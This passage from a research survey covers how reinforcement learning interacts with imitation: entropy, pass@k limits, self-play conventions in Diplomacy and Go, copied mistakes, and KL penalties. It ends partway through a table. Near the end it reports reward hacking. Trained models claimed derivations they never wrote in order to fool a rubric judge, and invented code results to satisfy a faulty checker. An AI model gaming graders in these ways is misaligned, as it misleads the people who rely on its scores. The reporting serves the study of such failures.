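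Timing may explain some of the inconsistency. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that runs with low entropy throughout training did worse, but that a difference in entropy only in the final steps hardly mattered. This makes sense if entropy helps the learner only while it is still searching. The models that kept more entropy were also easier to train on a later task.

Entropy can also collapse because of a software fault. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on models with up to a trillion parameters that had only been pretrained. In tests on a model with 104 billion parameters, entropy fell to zero and the reward crashed within about 800 steps. The cause was a rounding difference between the software that sampled the answers and the software that computed the updates. Correcting for the difference prevented both failures.

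### Does the starting model already contain the answers?

Besides capping accuracy, reinforcement learning could limit which problems a model can ever solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for this second limit by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each (pass@1), but the starting models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32B starting model led its trained version by about nine points with 128 attempts per problem. In one of the researchers' own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

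Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but makes it lose some others. On AIME 2024, the trained model solved almost no problems that the starting model had not. The starting model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers on two sampled problems, though two problems are weak evidence. When they raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's, it still solved fewer problems than the starting model when both were allowed many attempts per problem (large k), so lost entropy was only part of the explanation.

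Imitation had the opposite effect in their comparison. A 7B model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's worked answers solved more problems at every k than the model it started from. The stronger model's answers gave it solutions it would hardly ever have sampled by itself.

*ProRL* (2025) disputes the conclusion about reinforcement learning. It argues that earlier runs were too short and too narrow, and reports that prolonged training on varied tasks produced solutions its starting model did not find. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on problems that the starting models had failed in all of 1,024 attempts. Two versions of the ProRL model, also given 1,024 attempts, solved 7.8% and 9.6% of 115 such problems. Another model trained by reinforcement learning, Skywork-OR1-7B, solved 21% of the 99 that its starting model had failed. Two models trained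 on a stronger model's reasoning solved 59% and 66% of the problems their starting models had failed, but their training also differed in other ways.

Even the small gains are hard to interpret. A model that solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row, and then a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 1,024. The starting model would therefore solve some of these problems if given another 1,024 attempts, without any training. A benchmark made only of problems the starting model failed also can't be used to find problems it could solve before training but not after.

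*Ring-Zero* found that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing, which doesn't fully fit either side. The paper interprets this to mean that reinforcement learning first brings out abilities that pretraining left dormant and then makes them reliable, with pretraining still setting the outer limit. Some of the early rise may instead come from the model learning to finish its answers in the required form, which pretrained models often fail to do.

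### Which crossovers are real

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether the pass@k curves really cross, as both sides had assumed. Estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples, so a separate error bar at each k can mislead. Yang instead computed an error band for the whole difference between the two curves, and counted a crossover only if the trained model was clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one.

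Of nine public models tested with ordinary length limits, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine as evidence. The curves for all four visibly crossed, but three of the crossings could have been due to chance. Those three may still be real, because a test with 1,000 problems would detect a crossover as small as ProRL's only about one time in five.

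The length limit could also change whether the curves crossed. With 8,000 tokens per answer, the starting model of DeepScaleR-1.5B hit the limit in 31% of its attempts and DeepScaleR in 12%, and the curves did not cross. With 32,000 tokens, the curves crossed on the same problems.

Yang then gave four models 32,000 tokens and 128 attempts at each of 1,060 competition problems. A problem is "lost" if the starting model solved it at least once and the trained model never did. The "gained" column is calculated from the number of lost problems and the change in pass@128.

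| Trained model | Change in pass@1 (points) | Change in pass@128 (points) | Problems lost | Problems gained | Crossover supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | 33 | 12 | yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | 33 | 11 | yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | 14 | 22 | no |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | 22 | 21 | no |

These results settle part of the dispute. Every trained model solved some problems that its starting model had missed in 128 attempts, and failed some that its starting model had solved. Whether the curves cross depends on which group is larger, so reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a crossover. The two 1.5B models share one starting model and the two 7B models share another. Both starting models had already been through SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers, so the results directly test what happens when reinforcement learning follows imitation.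 The comparison doesn't show whether the 7B models did better because of their size or their training.

### How a model loses a problem it could solve

The losses were concentrated in a few problems. ProRL's starting model solved two of the AIME 2024 problems equally often, 14 times in 128. After reinforcement learning, the model solved one 105 times and the other never. On the lost problems, the 1.5B models nearly always finished their answers properly, but more than half the time they gave the same wrong answer. In about half the cases, it was the starting model's most common wrong answer. When Yang gave ProRL the first 128 tokens of a correct solution to nine lost problems, it never solved them. With 4,096 tokens, it succeeded 17% of the time.

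*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces such losses to problems whose correct answers are so rare that most groups of rollouts contain none, so the reward seldom reinforces those answers. This explains why training doesn't make them more likely, but groups without a correct answer produce no update, so something else must make the correct answers less likely. Yang had also removed every problem in DeepScaleR's training set from the test, so the damage to the test problems must have come from training on other problems.

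Liu's model suggests how this could happen. Suppose one strategy solves 80% of problems, another solves the remaining 20%, and the policy chooses each half the time. Pass@1 is 50% and pass@10 is 99.9%. Reinforcement learning shifts the policy toward the first strategy because it succeeds more often. Once the policy chooses it 95% of the time, pass@1 has risen to 77%, but pass@10 has fallen to 88% because the policy rarely tries the second strategy on the problems that need it.

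Liu proved that if each strategy is the only one that can solve some problems, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the chance of solving at least one problem. The loss disappears if one strategy is best everywhere, or if the policy can choose a strategy separately for each problem. Liu's conclusion that reinforcement learning can't widen what a model can solve is largely an assumption, because the model starts with a fixed list of strategies and can't build new ones. The theorem is more useful for explaining how gains on some problems can cause losses on others.

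In a controlled experiment, Yang trained the same pretrained 1.5B model either with GRPO or with SFT on 1,405 worked solutions, and tested the resulting models on 3,000 new problems. GRPO raised pass@1 by 23 points and SFT by 12. When the models were allowed up to 4,096 attempts at the harder problems, all four GRPO versions fell behind the starting model at around 200 attempts and ended 10 to 17 problems behind it. The SFT version stayed ahead of the starting model throughout and ended 24 problems ahead. GRPO also cut the number of different answers per problem from 18 to about 4, and SFT cut it to about 9. SFT therefore made the model's answers less varied while increasing the number of problems it could solve. The GRPO runs lasted only 100 updates, so they are weak evidence about prolonged training.

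### What pass@k can and cannot show

If pass@k falls, correct answers to some problems have become rarer, even if pass@1 has risen. But pass@k can't show that a model is unable to solve a problem. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 and one with a rate of 1 in 100,000 will both usually show no successes in 256 attempts. In 4,096 attempts, the model will almost certainly solve the first and has a 4% chance of solving the second. A language model gives some probability to every answer, so with enough attempts it would solve every problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on numbers of attempts that are practical to run.

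A correct final answer may also be a lucky guess. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. The starting model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems from a set of school mathematics questions, and to five of the six AIME 2024 problems they could judge.

Pass@k at large k also gives little information about whether a model can keep learning from reward. A crossover at 200 attempts mostly reflects problems that the model solves about once in 200 tries, and a group of eight answers to such a problem includes a correct one only 4% of the time. The model was therefore learning very little from those problems under GRPO even before it lost the ability to solve them. When training samples eight answers per problem, pass@8 is a better guide than pass@1024 to what the model can still learn.

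## How human conventions can hold a learner in place

A learner can sample every option often, receive a clear gradient, and still settle on what people already do if the value of an action depends on what others do. A driver in Britain gains nothing by keeping right, even though the roads would work just as well if everyone did. Keeping left is a *convention*, a pattern of behaviour that works because others follow it, though another might work as well or better. A learner that copies human players also copies their conventions. If it then practises with copies of itself (*self-play*), its partners start with the same conventions.

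### Settling on the worse of two options

Suppose two players each choose A or B without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 2 points if both choose A, 1 point if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If one player chooses A with probability p, the other gets an average of 2p points from choosing A and 1 − p from choosing B, so A is better only if p is above 1/3.

In self-play both players use the same policy, so p is also the learner's own probability of choosing A. The formula for the two-action example still applies, except that the advantage of A is now 3p − 1 instead of a constant d:

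dp/dt = 2(3p − 1) · p²(1 − p)².

If the learner starts above 1/3, the right-hand side is positive and the learner ends up always choosing A, while below 1/3 the right-hand side is negative and the learner ends up always choosing B. Each range of starting points is a *basin of attraction*, the set of starting policies from which training ends at the same solution.

A learner that starts by choosing A half the time learns to choose A and earns 2. If people choose A only 20% of the time and the learner begins by copying them, A earns 0.4 and B earns 0.8. Reinforcement learning then halves the probability of A in about 6 units of time and cuts it to 1% in about 58. A earns less as it becomes rarer, so the trend never reverses. The learner finishes with a reward of 1, half of what it would have earned without the human data.

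Here the gradient is large and points to B, so waiting doesn't help as it would if the good action were merely rare and a tiny gradient still pointed toward it. A really does earn only 0.4 with this partner, and trying it ten thousand times would only make that estimate more precise. Self-play could reach A only by passing through worse results, since the average reward falls from 0.72 at p = 0.2 to 0.67 at p = 1/3 before it starts to rise. Extra randomness would make A the better choice only if each player chose evenly at random in more than 44% of rounds.

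Whether B is a trap also depends on the learner's future partners. Among people who choose A 20% of the time, B is the right choice, and a learner that had taught itself to play A would earn half as much. Anyone who claims that human data traps a learner therefore needs to specify both the learner's partners and the alternative way of training.

### Steering self-play towards an existing convention

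Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, used this dependence on the starting point to help a learner fit into a group that already had a convention. The learner had seen only a few examples of the group's behaviour.

Lerer and Peysakhovich proved a theorem about a simple form of training for two players. Training starts from a random policy and replaces its actions with the observed ones in the situations where there are observations. The players then take turns switching to their best response to the other's policy. The theorem shows that observations never shrink the basin of attraction of the group's convention, and that at least one possible observation enlarges it. The proof assumes that the turn-taking always converges, and that moving one player closer to a convention also moves the other's best response closer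 to it.

The basin grows because observing the group can move a policy across its boundary. If we change the actions of a policy outside the basin to the conventional ones, one situation at a time, we end with the convention itself, so one of the changes must have carried the policy into the basin. Observing the group in that situation makes the same change. The argument also holds for a bad convention, so the theorem also describes how human data could lead a learner to B.

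A neural network has no separate entry for each situation to overwrite, so Lerer and Peysakhovich added a behaviour cloning term to every reinforcement learning update. With this method, which they call observationally augmented self-play, imitation continues throughout reinforcement learning. In theory, this can create stable outcomes that the game itself does not have. Suppose five players each earn one point for every other player who makes the same choice. They should all end up on the same option, but if training forces one of them to choose A, the other four can settle on B. Reducing the weight of the cloning term to zero over time avoids this, although a constant weight caused no visible problems in the experiments.

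In a traffic game, ten agents crossed a grid to reach their goals and lost points for collisions. Twenty runs of ordinary self-play produced two conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right, and an agent trained under one convention did badly among agents trained under the other. When self-play was augmented with just 20 observations, two for each agent, it learned which side to drive on. Cloning the same observations without self-play did not produce a competent driver.

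In a second game, a speaker used 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. There are 20 × 19 × 18, or 6,840, ways to assign a different symbol to each landmark, and pairs that had trained separately could not communicate. The augmented method again worked with relatively few observations, whereas cloning alone failed badly for the listener.

The third game was a version of the Stag Hunt, in which two agents can gather plants worth 1 point each or catch a stag together for 5 points each. Early in training the agents rarely reach the stag together, so hunting earns little and they learn to gather. No run of ordinary self-play found joint hunting. The augmented method often found it when given a moderate number of observations of agents that hunted, and it earned more than a pair of agents trained together without observations. Here imitation led the learner away from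 the worse convention, the opposite of its effect in the A-and-B game.

All the observations came from other trained agents, so these experiments show that demonstrations can select a convention, but they don't test human ones.

### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

The board game Diplomacy offers a test with human data. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, giving orders to all their units at the same time. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, but a unit often still needs another player's support to succeed. A support order must name the exact move the other unit makes, so players who expect different moves cannot help each other.

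*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a Diplomacy agent called DORA that was trained without any human games. A player may have more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn, far too many to compare. DORA's network therefore proposes a short list for each player, and a search finds a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own. DORA also tries altering the orders of neighbouring units and, if an altered action does better, adds it to the list. The network then learns to propose the actions that the search selected.

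In a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, DORA was superhuman. It played 26 games against five leading players, including the top-ranked one, and scored 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck.

The seven-player results were very different. Bakhtin and colleagues placed one copy of an agent among six copies of another, then reversed the arrangement. If the agents were equally good and compatible, the lone one would score one seventh, or 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier agent that combines search with networks trained on human games. The "human-started" agent began with such networks and then went through reinforcement learning much like DORA's.

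| First agent | Second agent | First agent's score among six of the second | Second agent's score among six of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| Human-started | SearchBot | 36.3% | 0.5% |
| Human-started | DORA | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| DORA | DORA, another run | 7.5% | 3.2% |

Each agent scored below an even share of 14.3% when it was outnumbered six to one, though SearchBot fell much further. SearchBot isn't simply weaker than DORA, because a lone DORA should then have beaten six SearchBots. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that DORA plays well within an equilibrium very different from the human one. The last row shows that two runs of the same method from different random starts were also incompatible, so the division isn't only between people and machines.

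The human-started agent provides the most direct evidence about imitation. It beat SearchBot in both arrangements, so reinforcement learning had made it much stronger without making it unable to play with human-like agents. It and DORA each did badly when playing with the other, which suggests that the starting policy influenced the equilibrium each one reached. But their training also differed in that the human-started agent chose from actions proposed by a fixed network that imitated people throughout its training games, and it did not use DORA's search for new actions.

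In Diplomacy, more self-play moved the human-started agent away from a way of playing that suited human-like partners. Its score against six SearchBots fell from 36.3% after 50,000 updates to 28.4% after 300,000. A version that could update the network proposing its actions scored only 20.5% after 100,000. In the A-and-B game, by contrast, a learner that starts on the human side of the boundary stays there for good.

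These matches also can't show that human play is worse than DORA's. The seven players' scores always add up to one, so seven copies of any agent playing together average 14.3%, whatever conventions they follow. No equilibrium can give everyone a higher reward, as A does, so one can be better than another only against a particular set of opponents.

### Agents meant to stay close to human play

When an agent will play with people, part of the goal is to stay close to their conventions. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presents two agents built for this purpose, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High. Both subtract a KL penalty for departing from a policy that imitates people, during training and in actual games.

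The penalty's strength varies. When a Diplodocus agent predicts what the other players may do, it assumes that some stick closely to human habits and others pursue their score more freely. It then chooses its own action with a weak penalty, so it can expect human-like behaviour from others without copying all of their mistakes.

Adding the lasting penalty to a human start appears to raise an agent's score in a mixed population of Diplomacy programs. DORA scored 13%, and a similar agent that started from human play scored 15%. Another human-started agent, whose action-proposing network stayed fixed during self-play, scored 20%. The two Diplodocus agents, which were trained with the penalty, scored 28% and 29%. As training went on, DORA and the agent with only a human start became worse at predicting human moves, while Diplodocus-High improved its score and still predicted them well.

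Bakhtin and colleagues then ran 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people didn't know which player was the agent. Diplodocus-High averaged 27%, Diplodocus-Low 26% and DORA 13%, with standard errors of three or four points. An agent trained to exploit a clone of human players averaged 23%. The Diplodocus agents clearly did better than DORA, but the results are too noisy to tell whether they also did better than the exploiting agent or the best people. An even share among seven players would be about 14%, so DORA, which had no human data, was about average when playing with people.

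### Why two-player zero-sum games are different

DORA beat people at the two-player game without human data. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so neither has a reason to coordinate. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Such a game may have many equilibria, but they all have the same value.

Suppose Ann and Bob have an equilibrium in which Ann wins v on average. Bob cannot push her result below v by changing his strategy, or he would already have done so. Ann's strategy therefore wins her at least v against anyone. Suppose there is another equilibrium in which Ann wins w. By the same reasoning, Bob's strategy there holds her to at most w, whatever she does. If Ann plays her strategy from the first equilibrium and Bob plays his from the second, her result is at least v and at most w, so v cannot exceed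 w. Swapping the two equilibria shows that w cannot exceed v either, so they are equal.

Players who learned different equilibria can therefore play each other without either doing worse, but in the A-and-B game, someone who learned A and someone who learned B both get nothing. A human habit in a two-player zero-sum game also can't persist just because everyone shares it. If the habit is suboptimal, some reply exploits it, and self-play rewards a learner for finding that reply.

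Simple self-play can cycle between strategies without reaching an equilibrium, as when a player of rock, paper, scissors learns paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again. Bakhtin and colleagues proved that a simplified version of their method, with a separate table entry for every state, converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The proof requires the learner to consider every legal action and visit every state infinitely often, so under these conditions the starting policy can delay convergence but not prevent it.

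Real training meets neither condition. When Bakhtin and colleagues trained an opponent solely to exploit the superhuman two-player DORA, the opponent won 90.5% of the time. DORA was therefore well short of an equilibrium, and starting from imitation could still affect how far a learner gets in a finite run.

The trap depends more on how much players need to cooperate than on how many there are. Self-play has also produced very strong agents for six-player poker, where players gain little from cooperating. The trap also weakens when a single learner makes both choices and sees the first before making the second. It can learn separately that A is the best reply to A, and once it has, starting with A earns 2. A language model that solves a mathematics problem alone is closer to this case than to Diplomacy. If it keeps to human methods, that is more likely because it rarely tries anything else.

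### AlphaGo Zero against AlphaGo Master

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so in principle starting from human games should not limit how well a learner finally plays. Yet Go is the most famous apparent example of human data holding a learner back. AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, became stronger than the earlier versions of AlphaGo that had started from them. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, wrote that the new technique was more powerful because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

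In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. This result is weak evidence about the effect of human data, because AlphaGo Lee also had an older kind of neural network. In a separate test, two changes to the network each raised performance by about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

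AlphaGo Master makes a better comparison. It used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and the same kind of network as AlphaGo Zero, but its training began with human games. It had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero won their 100-game match by 89 to 11. The programs differed in other ways, too:

| | AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Supervised learning from human games | Random weights |
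| Input to the network | Included features designed by people | Only the stones on the board, with recent history |
| Judging a position | Network plus fast simulated games | Network alone |
| Network size | Not reported | 40 residual blocks |
| Training | Length not reported | About 40 days and 29 million games |

A larger network or longer training might explain much of the result. In an online question session in 2017, Silver, the project's lead researcher, attributed the decision to stop after 40 days to people, resources and priorities, so AlphaGo Zero's final strength partly reflects the resources and priority it was given. *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength* reports his prediction about AlphaZero, a successor that taught itself chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. He expected the same algorithm, run with more computing power, to produce a system that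 could beat the old one 100–0. If he is right, a difference in computation alone could produce a score of 89–11.

Human games may also have influenced AlphaGo Master less directly than the table suggests. In a report on a talk that Silver gave in May 2017, Andy Okun wrote that both of Master's networks had trained on games that earlier versions of AlphaGo played against themselves. The two accounts are compatible if Master learned from human games first and from those self-play games later. Either way, some human influence would remain, because the earlier versions had learned from people.

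The Elo ratings are another reason for caution about the claim that human games hold a learner back. AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739, AlphaGo Master 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero 5,185. Master started by learning from human games, yet it achieved more than three quarters of the gain from Lee to Zero. If human games did limit Master, the limit was far above the level of the people who played them.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design only to imitate human games. It predicted professional moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network (54% against 49%), but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. This shows that reinforcement learning can beat imitation. Testing whether imitation harms the reinforcement learning that follows it would require training two copies of one program, identical except that one starts from human games, and Silver and colleagues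 report no such comparison.

AlphaGo Zero's victory therefore shows that superhuman Go does not require human games, but not that learning from them does lasting harm. Its training included safeguards against getting stuck. A search looked ahead before every move, and it mixed 25% random noise into the network's move probabilities at the current position so that it might examine moves to which the network gave low probability. Silver said the right kind of exploration was important for avoiding local optima. The same safeguards would presumably help a learner that began with human habits.

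Some of those habits were also strong play. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and saw no human games, yet it rediscovered several standard corner sequences that professionals use, though it later played new variations more often. According to Silver, it tried an unusual opening move late in training, then returned to one that people commonly play. Since it found these moves without human examples, people probably play them more because they are strong than because they are conventional.

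## When mistakes copied from demonstrators survive

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered some human moves because they were good, but other human habits are mistakes, and a learner that imitates people copies those too. A *systematic error* is a choice that demonstrators make repeatedly in the same kind of situation and that lowers reward regardless of what others do. Choosing B in the A-and-B game is not a systematic error, because B is the right choice among people who choose B. Random mistakes matter less, since they differ from person to person and a clone can average them out.

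Suppose 100 people face the same chess position. Forty find the best move, and the other 60 split evenly between four different blunders. A clone trained on their moves gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each blunder 0.15. At a sampling temperature close to zero, it almost always plays the most likely move, which is the best one. But if all 60 make the same blunder, that blunder becomes the most likely move, and the clone almost always plays it.

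*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found the averaging effect in real chess games. A model trained only on online games by players rated up to 1,000 played at about 1,500 when sampled at a temperature near zero. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not play better than those players, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to less varied data. Averaging leaves the mistakes that most players share, and only reward can correct those.

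### What reward needs to correct a mistake

A copied mistake can survive because the learner almost never tries the right option, as in the two-action example. GRPO also learns nothing about a mistake that every answer in a group contains, even when the answers earn different rewards. If all eight answers in the earlier group, two of them correct, open with the same muddled definition, that definition gets two pushes of +1.73 and six of −0.58, which cancel. The definition may be why six answers failed, but the group contains no answer without it for comparison.

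A partly correct option can also displace the correct one. Suppose a learner starts with a 0.6 probability of choosing a blunder with reward 0, a 0.35 probability of choosing a shortcut with reward 0.8, and a 0.05 probability of choosing the proper method, with reward 1. Each option's score changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of 0.33. The first update therefore raises the shortcut's score about five times as much as the proper method's.

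Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, constructed a problem in which the starting policy gives the best answer a probability of at least 1/6, but policy-gradient training drives that probability almost to zero while the average reward keeps rising. The number of updates needed to recover grows exponentially as the target approaches the best possible reward. The problem has one prompt, exact gradients and a separate score for each answer, which rules out sampling noise and shared parameters as causes. Adding a KL penalty towards the starting policy doesn't prevent the drop in probability.

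### How a KL penalty preserves a mistake

The penalty can do harm of its own, even when the learner samples the right option often and the reward favours it. Training then maximises the average reward minus the penalty. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one option to another must gain nothing, so r(a) − β log(π(a) / π0(a)) has to be the same for every option a, where r(a) is its reward, β is the penalty's coefficient and π0 is the imitation start. Rearranging gives a standard result, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) also states: the best policy is proportional to π0(a) · exp(r(a)/β). With two options, this becomes

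new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap / β).

Suppose demonstrators choose the right one of two options 5% of the time, or at odds of 1 to 19. If the right option's reward is higher by 1 and β is 0.5, the odds grow by a factor of e², or 7.4, to 0.39. The optimal policy is then right only 28% of the time, and further training or exploration won't improve it. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and the optimal policy is right 99.9% of the time. The optimal policy favors the right option only when β is below about 0.34.

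With β = 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty gives almost no protection to a mistake that lowers the reward by a full point. It gives much more to mistakes that lower the reward only slightly. If a bad habit reduces the success rate from 80% to 70%, the reward gap is only 0.1, and a policy that began by avoiding the habit 5% of the time ends up avoiding it 39% of the time. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so the figures for a real run will differ, but the penalty still outweighs small reward gaps most easily.

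The problem can be worse for robot policies, because a clone of a consistent expert may vary its actions very little. Correcting the clone's average steering angle by one degree adds 0.5 to the divergence if the angle's standard deviation is one degree, but 50 if it is a tenth of a degree. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) warns that the divergence can become extremely large in this way in states far from the demonstrations, where there is little data to justify such a narrow range of actions.

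Huang and colleagues recommend periodically resetting the reference to the current policy. Each reset applies the odds formula again, so at β = 0.5 the learner in the example goes from 5% to 28%, then 74%, then 96%. Dropping the penalty would also free the learner, but it is riskier when the reward is unreliable. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that with any positive penalty, the share of bad answers settles strictly between zero and one, so some mistakes always remain but a misleading reward can't make every answer bad.

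### Mistakes that the reward accepts

A reward that checks only the final answer does not directly penalize faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) used a verifier to score how self-contained a model's reasoning was. During reinforcement learning without SFT, the score fell from about 0.2 to below 0.1. After SFT on 512 expert solutions, it reached about 0.75 by the end of training. The quality of the reasoning depended heavily on the demonstrations, so flawed demonstrations could presumably do lasting damage too.

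Mistakes copied from demonstrations sometimes survive because the reward favours them. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer science questions, and a language model judged each answer against a rubric (a list of criteria) for that question. A larger model wrote the demonstrations for SFT. It could see the rubric and was told to maximise the score. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the answers for discussing the rubric or claiming to be good. The judge gave full marks to one answer that claimed to include a full derivation but didn't. When the judge regraded the flagged answers with instructions to ignore such claims, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

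A second model had learned to match the larger model's probabilities at each token of answers it wrote itself. The search flagged 1.7% of its answers, and regrading barely changed its score. Wang and colleagues suspect that the demonstrations contained some empty claims, which SFT passed on and the reward then amplified. However, in another SFT run without the instruction to maximise the score, reinforcement learning produced bare outlines that also earned undeserved credit. The judge was the weakness, and the demonstrations may only have influenced how the learner exploited it.

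In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added known faults to an arithmetic checker to isolate their effect on learning. Random marking errors only delayed learning, as did consistently rejecting certain correct answers, but consistently accepting wrong answers did lasting harm. When the checker passed any answer close to the right one, almost every answer was earning the reward by about step 50, and learning stalled. When it passed any output containing the word "python", the model learned to write code with invented results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. None of these mistakes came from demonstrations, but a checker that accepted a copied mistake would reinforce it in the same way.

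Reinforcement learning can greatly reduce a flaw when the reward checks for it directly. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a reward for correct format cut one kind of format failure from 24% to 2.5%.

### Copying the wrong cause

A clone can make systematic errors even when its demonstrators made none. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a driver whose dashboard has a light that comes on with the brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so a clone may learn to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the clone never starts braking.

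Ordinary validation doesn't reveal the problem, because the light predicts braking just as well in demonstrations the clone has not seen. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game where a clone that also saw the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that did not, but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies the common case in which a clone repeats the previous action. If an expert changes action once every 20 steps, a clone that always repeats the expert's previous action is right 95% of the time.

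A car that never brakes crashes, so this kind of error lowers the reward. de Haan and colleagues tested whether reward alone could identify the true causes. They trained one network to imitate the expert from random subsets of the inputs, which gave a different policy for each subset. They then ran these policies, recorded the total reward of each attempt, and increasingly favoured the inputs that went with high reward. On two simple control tasks, after tens of attempts, the method found the right inputs and performed nearly as well as a clone trained without the misleading input.

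Fine-tuning a single confused clone would be harder. The experiment provided a ready-made policy that ignored the misleading input, whereas a clone that relies on the brake light has to brake by chance while the light is off before it can learn to do so. If it almost never does, learning will take a long time. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) mentions the simpler precaution of removing the effects of the learner's own actions from its observations.

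### Imitated reasoning in vision-language models

Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT or RL?*, argue that language models that answer questions about images can imitate the style of good reasoning without reasoning well. The demonstrations came from DeepSeek-R1, which cannot see images and worked from written captions. Another model then removed references to the captions, and a checker kept only the solutions with correct answers. The student therefore learned to write as if it had reasoned from the image. Chen and colleagues call the result "pseudo reasoning paths", which are often long, hesitant and wrong.

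Two versions of Qwen2-VL-7B received the same GRPO training, with and without SFT first on 25,000 of these solutions. On six mathematical benchmarks, the instruction-tuned version averaged 32.5 without SFT and 19.8 with it, and the pretrained version averaged 30.7 without SFT and 25.7 with it. On a smaller model, SFT on 10,000 solutions raised the reward at the start of GRPO from about 0.05 to 0.20, but lowered the reward at the end from about 0.5 to 0.35.

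SFT clearly hurt these models, but it is less clear that imitation reasoning was the cause. SFT alone cut one three-billion-parameter model's average from 31.8 to 21.6, and the main GRPO runs lasted only 49 steps, which left little time to repair damage of any kind. The team had also picked solutions to which similar models assigned especially low probability, and earlier work found that models learn less from text unlike their own. Copied phrases of self-correction, such as "wait", cannot explain the GRPO results, because the team had excluded solutions with such phrases from the SFT data. The team did not measure how often the faulty reasoning patterns appeared before and after GRPO.

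### Recovering abilities lost in SFT

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, tracked a loss of ability through imitation and then reinforcement learning. OOD, or out-of-distribution, means unlike the training data. In one task, a model combines the values of four playing cards to make 24. Given 5, 4, 10 and 7, it can answer (7 − 5) × 10 + 4. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test. A model that had learned too firmly that a king is 10 would fail the test, even though its demonstrators had made no mistake.

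Llama-3.2-11B's OOD accuracy peaked at SFT checkpoint 140 and then declined, even as its accuracy under the training rule kept rising. Jin and colleagues started reinforcement learning from many of the checkpoints. It restored some of the lost accuracy only from checkpoints 420 to 1,200, and generally did not raise it above the early peak. Those checkpoints solved about 40% to 80% of problems under the training rule. The team suggests that reinforcement learning needs a balance of successes and failures. This explains the upper limit well but is less convincing for the lower one, since at 20% accuracy more than four fifths of groups of eight attempts would still contain both. The earlier checkpoints had also forgotten less, so there was less to recover.

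Reward may help here because it accepts every equation that makes 24, whereas SFT favours the demonstrated one.

In a broader test, the team trained two models by SFT on reasoning solutions and then by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Qwen-2.5-7B's average on six OOD benchmarks fell from 55.3 at its peak to 51.1 after SFT, then recovered to 54.6. The average hides an uneven recovery:

| Benchmark | Peak during SFT | End of SFT | After reinforcement learning |
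|---|---|---|---|
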